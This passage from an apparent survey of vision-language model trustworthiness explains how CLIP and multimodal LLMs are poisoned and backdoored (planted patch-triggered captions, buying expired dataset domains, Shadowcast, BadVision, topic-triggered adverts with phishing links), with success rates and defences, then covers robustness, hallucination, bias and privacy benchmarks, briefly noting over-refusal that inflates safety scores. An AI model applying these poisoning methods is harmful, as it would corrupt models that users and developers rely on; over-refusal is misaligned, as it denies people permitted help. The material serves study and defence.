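The attacks described so far target a model after training. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model's training examples, so the fault is in the weights before anyone uses the model. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. Ordinary accuracy tests rarely reveal a backdoor, because the test images don't contain the trigger.

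### Captions nobody checks

Human labellers choose the labels for a traditional image classifier, so someone who uploads a picture can't decide its label. CLIP and similar models instead learn from pictures and their captions on the web. Whoever publishes a picture usually writes the caption too, so an attacker can control both. CLIP's training set had about 400 million pairs, too many to check by hand. Developers run automatic cleaning, such as removing duplicates, but they designed it to remove accidental errors, and an attacker can get past it.

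Accidental captioning errors do surprisingly little damage because they are unrelated to each other and mostly cancel out. A poisoner's false captions are more harmful because they all train the model toward the same error.

The training objective treats every caption as true. For a batch of $B$ pairs, where picture $a_i$ has the embedding $f(a_i)$ and its caption $b_i$ the embedding $g(b_i)$, the image half of CLIP's loss is

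$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{f(a_i)\cdot g(b_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{f(a_i)\cdot g(b_j)/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss favours the best match. If a photograph of a harbour has a caption about a basketball game, training lowers the loss by moving the embeddings of the photograph and caption closer together. Large networks can memorise individual examples, so a few such pairs may be enough to make the model associate the harbour with basketball.

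Someone attacking the image encoder needs training to move the picture's embedding toward the caption's, but training could lower the loss by moving the caption's embedding instead. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, therefore paired the picture with several different captions about the same object, because it is easier for training to move one picture's embedding than to move all the captions' embeddings.

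### From planted pair to trigger

A backdoor attack on CLIP proceeds roughly as follows:

1. *Planting.* The attacker publishes a variety of pictures that all contain the same small patch, with captions about basketball.
2. *Collection.* A developer's software gathers these pairs along with millions of honest ones.
3. *Training.* The planted pictures have little in common except the patch, so the patch is the best predictor of their captions. The image encoder learns to place anything with the patch near "basketball".
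4. *Testing.* The developer measures accuracy on ordinary pictures and finds nothing wrong.
5. *Use.* Someone adds the patch to a picture of a dog, and the model labels it a basketball.

An attacker can cause a targeted error by pairing one particular picture with false captions in the training data. The model later misreads that picture but no others, and the attacker doesn't have to add a patch to it.

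Carlini and Terzis tried both attacks on an open-source version of CLIP, trained on 3 million captioned pictures from the web. With three planted pairs, or 0.0001% of the data, the model gave a randomly chosen picture the attacker's label 40% of the time, out of 1,000 possible labels. A backdoor took more. With 300 planted pairs, or 0.01%, it worked about 50% of the time, using a patch that covered about 0.5% of the picture. (*Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a review, puts the share at less than 0.1%, which is correct but ten times too loose.)

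Two unrelated pictures normally had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in this model. Adding the patch to both raised it to 0.78, so the encoder was responding mostly to the patch.

Earlier attacks on classifiers typically needed to poison about 1% of the training data, which would be 30,000 pictures here. This comparison somewhat overstates the newer attack's advantage, because the earlier attackers had to keep every label correct.

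### Getting altered pictures into a dataset

These experiments assume that the attacker's pictures end up in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could make sure of that. Many large collections are only lists of web addresses and captions, because storing the pictures would be expensive and raise copyright problems. Each developer has to download the pictures, and by then some of the domain names have expired. Whoever buys an expired domain can put any picture at the listed address.

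At 2023 prices, an attacker could spend $60 a year on expired domains and control at least 0.01% of the 408 million captioned pictures listed in LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures. Researchers bought a few expired domains for each of ten collections, served no pictures from them, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The list fixes the captions, so the buyer has to find addresses whose captions already name the right object. This makes the attack more expensive than the $60 figure implies. Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack with a budget of $1,000 by replacing pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M. When they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the collection, the trained model gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of cases. Attempts to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe succeeded more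 than 90% of the time. The 60% is a rough estimate because it comes from one trained model and ten target labels.

They also searched two collections for signs that someone had already done this, looking for domains whose owner and pictures had both changed. The only match belonged to a reseller whose site returned adverts.

Text collections have a similar weakness. Wikipedia publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule, so a vandal can edit an article just before the snapshot and leave moderators no time to revert the change. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could reach 6.5% of English articles if Wikipedia did nothing to block the accounts making them.

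### Shadowcast: true-looking captions, false lessons

Generative models are trained further on a smaller set of pictures and detailed answers. Someone may inspect this set, and a picture of a burger captioned "healthy salad" would stand out. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this mismatch. It pairs a picture of, say, a nutritious meal with a text that praises its vitamins, and changes the pixels slightly so that the vision encoder responds as it would to a picture of junk food. This applies to training pictures the same embedding match that fools an intact encoder.

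A person who inspects the altered picture sees a healthy meal with a fitting description, but the model receives vectors for junk food and learns to associate them with praise for vitamins. When a user later uploads an unaltered photograph of a burger, the model describes it as nutritious, even though the photograph contains no trigger.

Xu and colleagues added 50 poisoned examples to 3,500 clean ones and trained LLaVA on the combined set, of which about 1.4% was poisoned. The model then identified Donald Trump as Joe Biden in more than 95% of test pictures, and a "check engine" light as a low fuel warning in more than 80%. With 30 poisoned examples, the success rate was already above 60%.

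Persuasive descriptions are more worrying, because they can mislead someone who would notice a wrong name. Human raters found the poisoned model's descriptions coherent and mostly relevant to the picture. But in one of the two persuasion tests, which used pictures of children playing video games, the unpoisoned LLaVA already described the games as good for physical health about half the time, so only the increase above that level is due to the attack.

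Shadowcast generally still worked, though less well, when Xu and colleagues made the poisoned examples with a different model's encoder. It also seems limited to one concept at a time. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tried to make a model poisoned with Shadowcast detect a cat in any picture, and succeeded 3.4% of the time. The rate was 86% when they restricted both the poison and the tests to pictures of golden retrievers.

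### A compromised encoder

Liu and Zhang's own attack, BadVision, requires no planted web pictures. Someone downloads a public vision encoder, retrains it on 5,000 pictures and publishes the altered version. Any multimodal model that a developer builds on it inherits the backdoor. The retraining minimises a sum of three losses:

$$L = L_e + \lambda_1 L_u + \lambda_2 L_f$$

The first term, $L_e$, makes every picture with the trigger produce nearly the same embedding as one target picture. $L_u$ keeps the output for clean pictures close to that of the original encoder, much as FARE does for defense. $L_f$ does the same for pictures with other disturbances, so that only the exact trigger activates the backdoor. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the relative weights of the terms.

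The trigger is a faint pattern, with a maximum strength of 8/255, that works on every picture. It made LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 describe the target, for example a cat on a carpet, 98% to 100% of the time. With an unmodified encoder, a universal pattern of the same strength worked only 10% to 53% of the time on LLaVA and at most 3% on MiniGPT-4. The backdoor in the smaller LLaVA also carried over to a larger version without further training.

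The false picture reaches the language model as ordinary vectors, so the model can discuss it throughout a conversation. Older backdoors mostly made a model insert a fixed sentence, which a user would soon find odd.

Liu and Zhang also tested how well Carlini and Terzis's method could make an encoder represent triggered pictures like a particular target picture. The average similarity between the triggered pictures and the target rose from 0.23 to 0.27 at best. A caption such as "a cat on a carpet" leaves out the cat's colour and the rest of the room, so planted captions give an attacker only crude control over the detailed vectors a language model receives. The low poison rates needed to change CLIP's labels therefore don't imply that an attacker could control LLaVA's descriptions with as little poisoned data.

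### A topic as the trigger

An attacker often can't put a patch into the photographs other people take. Yin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-Activated Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, used a topic as the trigger instead, so the user sets off the backdoor by asking an ordinary question. When the model's answer mentions a car in the picture, the model adds a car brand and an advertising slogan, in some versions with a phishing link. If the user asks about the cows in the same picture, the answer is normal.

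The attacker here is a company or individual who fine-tunes a model and then distributes it. Yin and colleagues used 400 pictures per topic, with conversations, and added the slogan to the relevant answers. After ordinary fine-tuning on this data, the model often misplaced the slogan or left it out, because the slogan has little to do with the sentence before it. They therefore added a loss term that strengthens the model's attention to the words for the object and the brand.

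The slogan then appeared in 95% to 100% of the answers that mentioned the topic and was absent from at least 96% of the others. On a medical model, the attack inserted a drug advert in 98% of answers about pneumonia and in all answers about a collapsed lung. A slogan with a link is fairly conspicuous, but a patient might take it for a recommendation.

The table compares the attacks. The last column gives the effect on the model's performance when the backdoor or false association is not involved.

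| Attack | Planted examples | Share of training data | Success | Effect on normal performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one chosen picture | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% | no significant loss |
| CLIP, patch as trigger | 300 | 0.01% | about 50% | no significant loss |
| Shadowcast, wrong label | 50 | 1.4% | over 80% and over 95% | nearly unchanged on two benchmarks |
| BadVision | none (encoder retrained on 5,000 pictures) | not applicable | 98–100% | 1.4 points lower on average over eight benchmarks |
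| Topic as trigger | 400 pictures, used by the distributor | not applicable | 95–100% | 33.3 against 32.9 before, on one benchmark |

The success rates in the last two rows are higher mainly because the attacker controls the training. An attacker who can only plant data cannot be sure that the developer's training will produce the intended effect.

### Does a larger dataset need more poison?

If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, it becomes harder as datasets grow. At 0.01%, an attacker must plant 300 pairs in a collection of 3 million pictures and 230,000 in one of 2.3 billion. If the attack instead needs a fixed number of pairs, 300 would be enough for both collections, and the larger one would help the attacker by offering more places to plant them.

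The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of documents, rather than a fixed share of the training data, comes from language models. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents meant to make each model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required a fixed share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

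The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

A likely explanation is that clean data almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to change how the model responds to the trigger. However, the backdoors in this study were simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted early in training survive the safety training that commercial models later receive.

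All of their models process only text. Carlini and Terzis had already run a smaller test on captioned pictures in 2021. A backdoor from 300 planted picture-caption pairs worked equally well whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75 planted pairs, it worked well in datasets of up to about a million pairs and then weakened. This suggests that the number of planted pairs needed is also nearly fixed, though it may rise slowly as the dataset grows. Larger networks were also easier to backdoor. One with a million parameters never learned the trigger, and one with 30 million always did.

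Targeted errors fit the pattern less well. Three planted pairs in 3 million succeeded 40% of the time, but 15 in a different collection of 15 million succeeded only 20% of the time. Part of the difference could be chance, because each rate comes from a few dozen trained models. But unlike an artificial patch, which has no look-alikes, the chosen picture is also likely to have more of them in a larger collection, and those with correct captions would pull its embedding back.

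Neither study covers a generative multimodal model, so it is unclear how many poisoned examples Shadowcast would need in a training set of 500,000. If success depends on the number of poisoned examples, 50 might still be enough, but if it depends on their share of the training set, the attacker would need about 7,000.

### Defences and their assumptions

*Filtering* works only if poisoned pairs look different from clean ones. A filter can use an existing CLIP model to discard pictures that don't match their captions, which should remove crude false captions if that model isn't poisoned too. The filter has to run after the download, because an expired domain can change hands after the pictures on the list have been checked. Shadowcast's examples would pass a human check. An automatic filter might do better, since the altered pixels make an encoder represent the picture as junk food, which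 doesn't match its text about vitamins. Xu and colleagues did not test any filters, but they found that JPEG compression of the training pictures stopped the attack on only one of four tasks.

Publishers of a dataset can also list a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code computed from the file, so that downloaders can reject any picture that has changed. This assumes that the picture was harmless when they listed it, and it rejects many pictures that changed for innocent reasons. Of 3.3 million pictures in one collection from 2018, Carlini and colleagues found 2.9 million still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Websites had resized or re-encoded most of those that didn't match. A more tolerant hash would accept these, but an attacker could design pictures to pass it.

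*Retraining* on clean data works only if the developer has such data and the training reaches the affected part of the model. In Souly and colleagues' tests, further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor. Yin and colleagues found that 200 clean conversations barely affected their backdoor, while 600 weakened it considerably. But developers of models like LLaVA usually freeze the vision encoder, so retraining the rest would leave a BadVision backdoor in place.

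CleanCLIP, which Bansal and colleagues published in 2023, retrains the encoders themselves with a combined loss:

$$L_{\text{CleanCLIP}} = \lambda_1 L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{SS}}$$

$L_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the usual loss on clean pairs. $L_{\text{SS}}$ compares each picture only with an altered copy of itself, such as a crop, and each caption only with a reworded copy. A backdoor is a false link between a visual pattern and certain words. Learning from pictures without captions weakens this link by encouraging the encoder to represent what is in the picture besides that pattern. The method doesn't require the developer to know the trigger, but BadCLIP, an attack from later the same year, is designed to survive this kind of retraining.

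*Trigger detection* assumes that a backdoor leaves a measurable trace. The detector DECREE searches for a small pattern that gives all pictures similar embeddings, and flags an encoder if the pattern is less than 10% of the largest possible size. It caught an older encoder attack in both encoders that Liu and Zhang tested. DECREE missed BadVision because the third term in the attack's loss trains the encoder to ignore the patterns such a search would find. The smallest patterns it found were 22% and 50% of the maximum, close to the values for clean encoders. Many other detectors test one label at a time, but a model that writes free text has no fixed list of labels.

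Some defences look for signs of a backdoor while the model is in use. Rong, Huang and colleagues propose one for services that fine-tune a model on a customer's data in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*. They vary the wording of the question and check whether the answer changes accordingly. This suits backdoors that produce a fixed text whatever the user asks. It should be less effective against BadVision, where the model answers each question sensibly but about the wrong picture, or against a topic trigger that only adds a sentence to an otherwise normal answer.

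*Unlearning* tries to remove one association without retraining everything. A simple version raises the loss on suspected poison while keeping it low on clean data:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) - \beta L_{\text{suspect}}(\theta)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training pushes the model away from the suspected examples. If it is too large, the model can lose abilities it should keep. The method also assumes that someone has found the poisoned examples or reconstructed the trigger, so it has the same weaknesses as filtering and detection. A topic trigger is especially difficult because the developer has to remove the advert without removing what the model knows about cars.

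Compromised encoders are simpler to guard against. Before using an encoder, a developer can compare the file's hash with the one the original publisher released, and the two won't match if BadVision has changed the weights. But a matching hash only shows that nobody has altered the file since its release, and the publisher may have trained the encoder on poisoned web images.

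## Errors, leaks and bias without an attacker

A wrong answer does the same harm to the person relying on it whether an attacker caused it or the model made a mistake. Trustworthiness therefore also covers failures that occur without an attacker. The call for papers for the TrustVLM workshop, *Toward Trustworthy Vision-language Models in the Wild* (2026), lists distribution shift, hallucination, fairness and privacy alongside adversarial attacks and prompt injection. When no adversary is searching for the worst input, how often a failure happens matters as much as how severe it can be.

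### Distribution shift and effective robustness

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Ni and Goyal observe in *Shift Happens* that multimodal models do well on curated tests but often fail unpredictably in the real world, where an input may be missing or of poor quality.

Even a small change in the test images can make a model less accurate. ImageNetV2 is a second test set for ImageNet, which researchers collected later by nearly the same procedure. Models trained on ImageNet typically lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on it, although people do equally well on both sets. In 2021, CLIP lost only 6 points. It also lost less accuracy than earlier models on sketches, artworks and objects photographed from unusual angles, where years of work on training methods had not produced similar gains.

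Comparing raw accuracy under a shift can mislead, because models that do better on ordinary pictures usually do better on shifted ones too. Researchers therefore measure *effective robustness*, the accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

The function $\beta$ is a curve fitted to many models trained on ImageNet. If such models score 63% on ImageNetV2 when they score 75% on ImageNet, a new model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points.

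CLIP was more robust than earlier models, but it differed from them in several ways, so the cause was unclear. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the possible causes separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. For 463,622 ImageNet pictures, they recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that the photographers had written on Flickr. They trained one model on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with ImageNet's labels. The two models were about equally robust, but both were much less robust than CLIP, so learning from captions could not by itself explain CLIP's robustness.

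They then kept the varied pictures and removed nearly all the language. They trained a network on 15 million Flickr images without captions, then on labels made by searching the captions for class names. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on the same collection with full captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%.

Fang and colleagues concluded that the more diverse training pictures explained almost all of CLIP's gain in robustness. Captions helped only indirectly, by letting developers use varied pictures without labelling them. The size of the training set alone doesn't explain the gain, since earlier studies found that training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but not effective robustness. But the Flickr models were much less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023)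 describes the cause as an open question.

Mixing random guesses into a good model's answers can raise its effective robustness while making it less useful, because random guesses are as accurate after a distribution shift as before it. When Fang and colleagues varied the wording of CLIP's candidate captions, the few gains in effective robustness came entirely from this kind of drop in accuracy.

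### Blurred, flipped and resized pictures

Multimodal models that write answers have their own weaknesses. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models on multiple-choice questions about pictures. It applied 49 kinds of change to the pictures, most at three strengths, for a total of 133 settings.

How bad a picture looked was a poor guide to how far the models' scores fell. On MMBench, which mainly tests perception, strong darkening lowered the scores of nine of the models by an average of 1.6 points, while mild glass blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1. Turning a picture upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 graded changes did at full strength. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from changes that involved resizing and warping. Resizing is a particular concern because software often does it automatically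 before the picture reaches the model.

To interpret such losses, Saxena and colleagues also removed the pictures altogether. They call the resulting drop in accuracy the *visual gain* and express the damage from each change as a share of it:

$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{no image}}} \times 100\%$$

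Molmo2-8B answered 88.4% of the MMBench questions correctly with pictures and 40.0% without, a gain of 48.4 points. Its worst loss, 33.9 points, was 70% of that gain. On a harder set of exam-style questions, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with pictures and 24.4% without, so even a useless picture could lower its score by only about 7 points. A small loss on such a test may just mean that the model barely used the picture.

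Larger models were not reliably more robust. The smallest InternVL3.5 model lost more than a tenth of its accuracy in 9.8% of settings and the largest did so in 9.0%, while the figure was 3.8% for both the smallest and largest Qwen3-VL models. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark that found only a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness.

Saxena and colleagues recommend training on resized and warped pictures but did not test this. A developer can at least run the test pictures through the same resizing and compression software that the finished product uses, which would expose some of these failures before release.

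### Hallucinated objects

A model hallucinates when it describes something that its input doesn't support, such as a fork beside a plate when the photograph shows only a spoon. This happens with ordinary photographs, although an attacker can cause a similar error by altering pixels. One likely cause is that the language model has learned which things usually appear together, and these associations outweigh weak visual evidence.

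In *MMDT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on questions about objects, numbers, colours, positions and actions. The questions included complications such as a misleading context, an unusual combination of objects or distorted text. The best model, Amazon's Nova Pro, answered 46.9% correctly, and GPT-4o answered 44.6% correctly. These results overstate how often the models err in everyday use, because the researchers chose the questions on which three other models had done worst.

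The averages also hide large differences. Nova Lite scored 80.4% and Mini-InternVL 8.2% when given a misleading context, but they scored 42.4% and 44.6% on questions about objects that often or rarely occur together. Hallucination therefore seems to be several weaknesses that produce similar-looking errors.

One remedy, visual contrastive decoding, changes how the model chooses each word. It runs the model on the picture $v$ and on a distorted copy $v'$, then favours words whose scores $\ell$ depend on seeing the picture clearly:

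$$\ell_{\text{new}}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell(y \mid v) - \alpha\,\ell(y \mid v')$$

Suppose "fork" scores 3.0 with the clear picture and 2.9 with the distorted one, while "spoon" scores 2.8 and 1.5. The model would normally write "fork". With $\alpha = 1$, the new scores are 3.1 for "fork" and 4.1 for "spoon", so the model writes "spoon".

Another remedy, RLAIF-V, trains the model on feedback from another AI system about which answers fit the picture. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with contrastive decoding on LLaVA-1.5. RLAIF-V raised the score for basic perception from 66.9 to 74.6, but on a broader measure that also covers reasoning, both remedies did slightly worse than the original model's 54.1, with 50.4 for RLAIF-V and 52.6 for contrastive decoding. Both also made the model easier to mislead. Its score on questions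 with misleading text or pictures fell further, from 48.4 to 38.4 with RLAIF-V and to 39.8 with contrastive decoding.

### When text and picture disagree

Sometimes the user supplies false information by accident. A delivery note might list 12 boxes when the photograph shows 10. A model that relies too heavily on text will report 12, even though the note contains no planted instruction.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, measured this bias in ten models. They added correct, false or irrelevant text to questions about pictures, along with a warning that the text might be wrong. They then looked at cases where a model gave different answers from the picture alone and the text alone, and calculated the *text preference ratio*:

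$$\mathrm{TPR} = \frac{p_{\text{text}}}{p_{\text{text}} + p_{\text{image}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{text}}$ is the share of cases in which the model, given both inputs, kept its text-based answer, and $p_{\text{image}}$ is the share in which it kept its image-based answer. The table shows results for everyday photographs.

| Model | Accuracy, no added text | Accuracy, false text | Text preference with false text |
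|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

Qwen2-VL-7B was the most accurate model when no text was added, but its accuracy fell 35 points when the added text was false. Its text preference was about the same as GPT-4o's, so the false text probably led it to many answers that matched neither the text nor the picture.

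Deng and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from training on much more text than multimodal data. With $N$ text examples and $M$ multimodal ones, their upper bound on the error for multimodal data contains the term $\frac{N}{N+M}\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$ reflects the mismatch between the two kinds of data. The corresponding term for text is $\frac{M}{N+M}\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$. With nine text examples for each multimodal one, the weight is 0.9 for multimodal data and 0.1 for text. This makes the explanation plausible, but an upper bound on error doesn't determine which of two conflicting inputs a model follows.

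Telling the model to focus on the image helped only slightly. The best remedy was further training on 1,000 examples that mixed text-only tasks, plain picture questions, and picture questions with correct, false or irrelevant text. This raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy with false text from 50.8% to 82.7%, but lowered its accuracy with correct text from 92.8% to 87.0%. The benefit was smaller on mathematical diagrams. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) also studies this bias.

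### Unequal treatment of groups

A model can treat groups unequally by making more mistakes for one than for another, and its overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose a model reads 900 scans from one group of patients with 95% accuracy and 100 from another with 75%. Its overall accuracy is 93%, but the smaller group's error rate is five times the larger group's.

A model's answers can also favour one group, for example when it chooses which applicant to hire. MMDT measures this bias with a score that is 0 when a model spreads its choices evenly across groups. For decisions on hiring, admissions and loans, GPT-4o scored 0.248 and Llama 3.2 scored 0.018. MMDT attributes Llama's low score to excessive refusals, so it isn't strong evidence that the model is fair.

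An even spread can also be wrong, since some questions have a historical answer. MMDT therefore adds an overcorrection score, which rises when a model sacrifices historical accuracy for fairness. Llama 3.2 scored 0.995 and GPT-4o scored 0.152. The three models with the most skewed choices had the lowest overcorrection scores. None of these scores measures whether a model misreads one group's scans more often.

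In Zhang and colleagues' 2025 comparison, the most effective remedy for biased answers was training on VLGuard, a set of about 2,000 safety examples from which the model mostly learns to refuse. It raised LLaVA-1.5's score for bias and preference from 38.5 to 82.6. Such training can stop a model from ranking job applicants by appearance, but it doesn't help a patient whose scan the model misreads. For that problem, developers have to measure accuracy separately for each group and collect more data where the model does worst. Fang and colleagues' results suggest this approach is promising, though they did not test it on groups of people.

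### What a model can reveal about people

A model can violate someone's privacy by reproducing personal material from its training data or by working out private facts from a new photograph. Xu and colleagues tested both.

One study tested whether eight image generators reproduced training data by giving them about 1,000 captions about named people and their lives, taken from a widely used public web collection, and comparing the results with the original pictures. It found no clear pixel-for-pixel copies, but some generators reproduced particular celebrities, paintings and stock-photo watermarks. The average similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the new and original pictures ranged from 0.63 to 0.78. The watermarks are better evidence of memorisation than these averages, because a generator that only follows the caption will also produce a similar picture.

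The usual remedy is to remove duplicates before training, since models memorise repeated examples more easily. This works less well for a celebrity who appears in thousands of different pictures. MMDT has no equivalent test of training-data leaks for models that answer in text.

The test used 1,816 newly collected street views from nine countries, without obvious landmarks. GPT-4o named the right country 98.2% of the time, the right city 60.2% and the right postal code 27.1%. Only one model ever refused, in at most 1.6% of cases. Deleting the location data that a phone stores with a picture doesn't prevent the model from locating it, because the model recognises the place from the scene.

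Models could also infer personal traits. Given 435 selfies and identity photographs of 29 people, they often estimated age to within three to five years, and they identified ethnicity more accurately than age. GPT-4o frequently refused these requests, so developers can evidently restrict such inferences.

Training a model to refuse is the best-tested remedy for requests for personal details. Zhang and colleagues used SPA-VL, a collection of better and worse answers to the same requests. LLaVA-1.5 refused to reveal private details from earlier in a conversation 10.3% of the time after training only on the better answers, and every time after training on both. These tests did not cover requests to guess where a photo was taken. Refusing those is harder to justify, because someone sorting old holiday photos may ask the same question about the same kind of picture as someone stalking a stranger.

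### Trustworthiness as a test suite

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiTrust*, divide trustworthiness into truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy, and split each into two parts, such as jailbreaks and toxic content under safety. They tested 21 models on 32 tasks. Some tasks have a correct answer, while for others software counts refusals or rates the response. On a sample, GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.91.

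Several tasks examine whether adding a picture changes how a model handles text it could process without one. In one task, the conversation contains private details such as passwords. LLaVA-NeXT refused to reveal them in 51% of cases without a picture, 25.7% with an unrelated picture and 1.5% with a related one. A text-only safety test would miss this drop. Commercial models generally did better than open ones across the suite, even where the open models had caught up in general ability.

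MMDT covers safety, hallucination, fairness, privacy, adversarial robustness and distribution shift, for both image generators and models that read pictures. The table shows some results for five models that read pictures.

| Model | Harmful responses | Correct on hallucination test | Group unfairness in decisions (0 is best) | Overcorrection (0 is best) | Correctly guessed city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
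| GPT-4V | 1.4% | 42.2% | 0.235 | 0.158 | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.9% | 44.6% | 0.248 | 0.152 | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 16.1% | 44.6% | 0.018 | 0.995 | 41.6% |
| Nova Pro | 26.0% | 46.9% | 0.117 | 0.495 | 34.5% |
| LLaVA | 62.1% | 31.4% | 0.050 | 0.500 | 12.2% |

No model led on every dimension. LLaVA appears to protect location privacy best, but only because it is bad at recognising places.

MultiTrust-X, the 2025 successor to MultiTrust, covers 30 models and compares eight remedies. *CSR-Bench* (2026) is a newer suite for safety and reliability across text and images. The newest commercial models in MultiTrust-X and MMDT date from 2024, so the rankings are a poor guide to current products. The relationships between the dimensions they measure are more likely to hold for newer models.

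### One property or several?

MultiTrust provides only limited evidence that models that do well on one dimension of trustworthiness tend to do well on the others, as they would if trustworthiness were a single property. The correlation between overall trustworthiness and general capability was 0.60, and 0.69 in its successor. The higher figure means that capability accounts for about 48% of the variation in trustworthiness between models. Some of this correlation arises because the truthfulness tasks and the capability benchmarks both reward accurate answers.

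Scores for truthfulness, avoiding toxic output and recognising private information tended to rise together, probably because all three depend on understanding the picture. Most of the other dimensions were only weakly related.

Combining such different scores into one total can hide trade-offs. The next table shows Zhang and colleagues' 2025 results for LLaVA-1.5 with various remedies. Higher is better in every column, and the total is the unweighted average of ten component scores, five of which are shown.

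| Version | Total | Truthful without misleading input | Truthful with misleading input | Resists adversarial examples | Resists jailbreaks | Protects private details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.5 | 54.1 | 48.4 | 28.5 | 37.4 | 26.8 |
| RLAIF-V | 55.4 | 50.4 | 38.4 | 37.3 | 56.4 | 64.8 |
| FARE encoder | 50.2 | 45.6 | 35.3 | 75.0 | 45.4 | 27.5 |
| VLGuard | 67.4 | 48.0 | 38.8 | 34.4 | 97.6 | 75.2 |
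| SPA-VL | 66.0 | 48.1 | 40.3 | 29.6 | 91.8 | 99.3 |

VLGuard raised the total score by 19 points, but truthfulness fell on both measures. Tests on jailbreaks, bias and private details account for 81% of the gain, and a refusal usually counts as a success in all three. The model also began many answers with an apology when the task was only to point out hazards in a picture. Even with RLAIF-V, which is meant to reduce hallucination, the higher total comes from other dimensions.

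Training on written reasoning reduced this trade-off. Zhang and colleagues rewrote VLGuard's answers so that the model explained the risk before it answered. The retrained model still refused at least 98.7% of jailbreak attempts, and it scored 55.0 on harder questions about pictures, compared with 50.8 after ordinary refusal training. That was still below the original model's score of 61.3.

Gains and losses can also offset each other in an overall score. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) reports results for a text model compressed by removing some of its weights. In one version, its fairness score rose from 44.7% to 54.5%, while its ethics, privacy and robustness scores each fell by 5 to 7 points. The overall score fell only from 64.0% to 61.4%.

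The choice of weights alone can change a ranking. For most models, MMDT's average for adversarial robustness weights the three tasks by number of images, but for the two Nova models it weights them equally. Nova Pro therefore ranks ninth of ten, with 78.9%. Weighted by number of images, its average is 87.2%, which would put it third.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting a profile of scores across eight dimensions, with overrides for critical failures. Suppose two models are scored on five dimensions. One scores 76 on each, while the other scores 90 on four and 20 on safety. Both average 76, but a rule that requires at least 50 on safety rejects the second. Someone still has to choose the threshold, but the choice is visible.

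Developers have good reason to test all the dimensions together, even without computing a total score. A developer who tested RLAIF-V only on object recognition would see an improvement but miss the increased vulnerability to misleading input. A broad suite of tests catches such side effects. "Trustworthiness" is a useful heading for the suite, but the evidence doesn't support treating it as a single quantity.

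A high score on one task does not guarantee success on a related one. In MultiTrust, models averaged 72.3% accuracy when judging whether a picture contained private information. Average accuracy fell to 55.3% when they had to judge whether a question about the picture asked for that information, and most models did no better than guessing.

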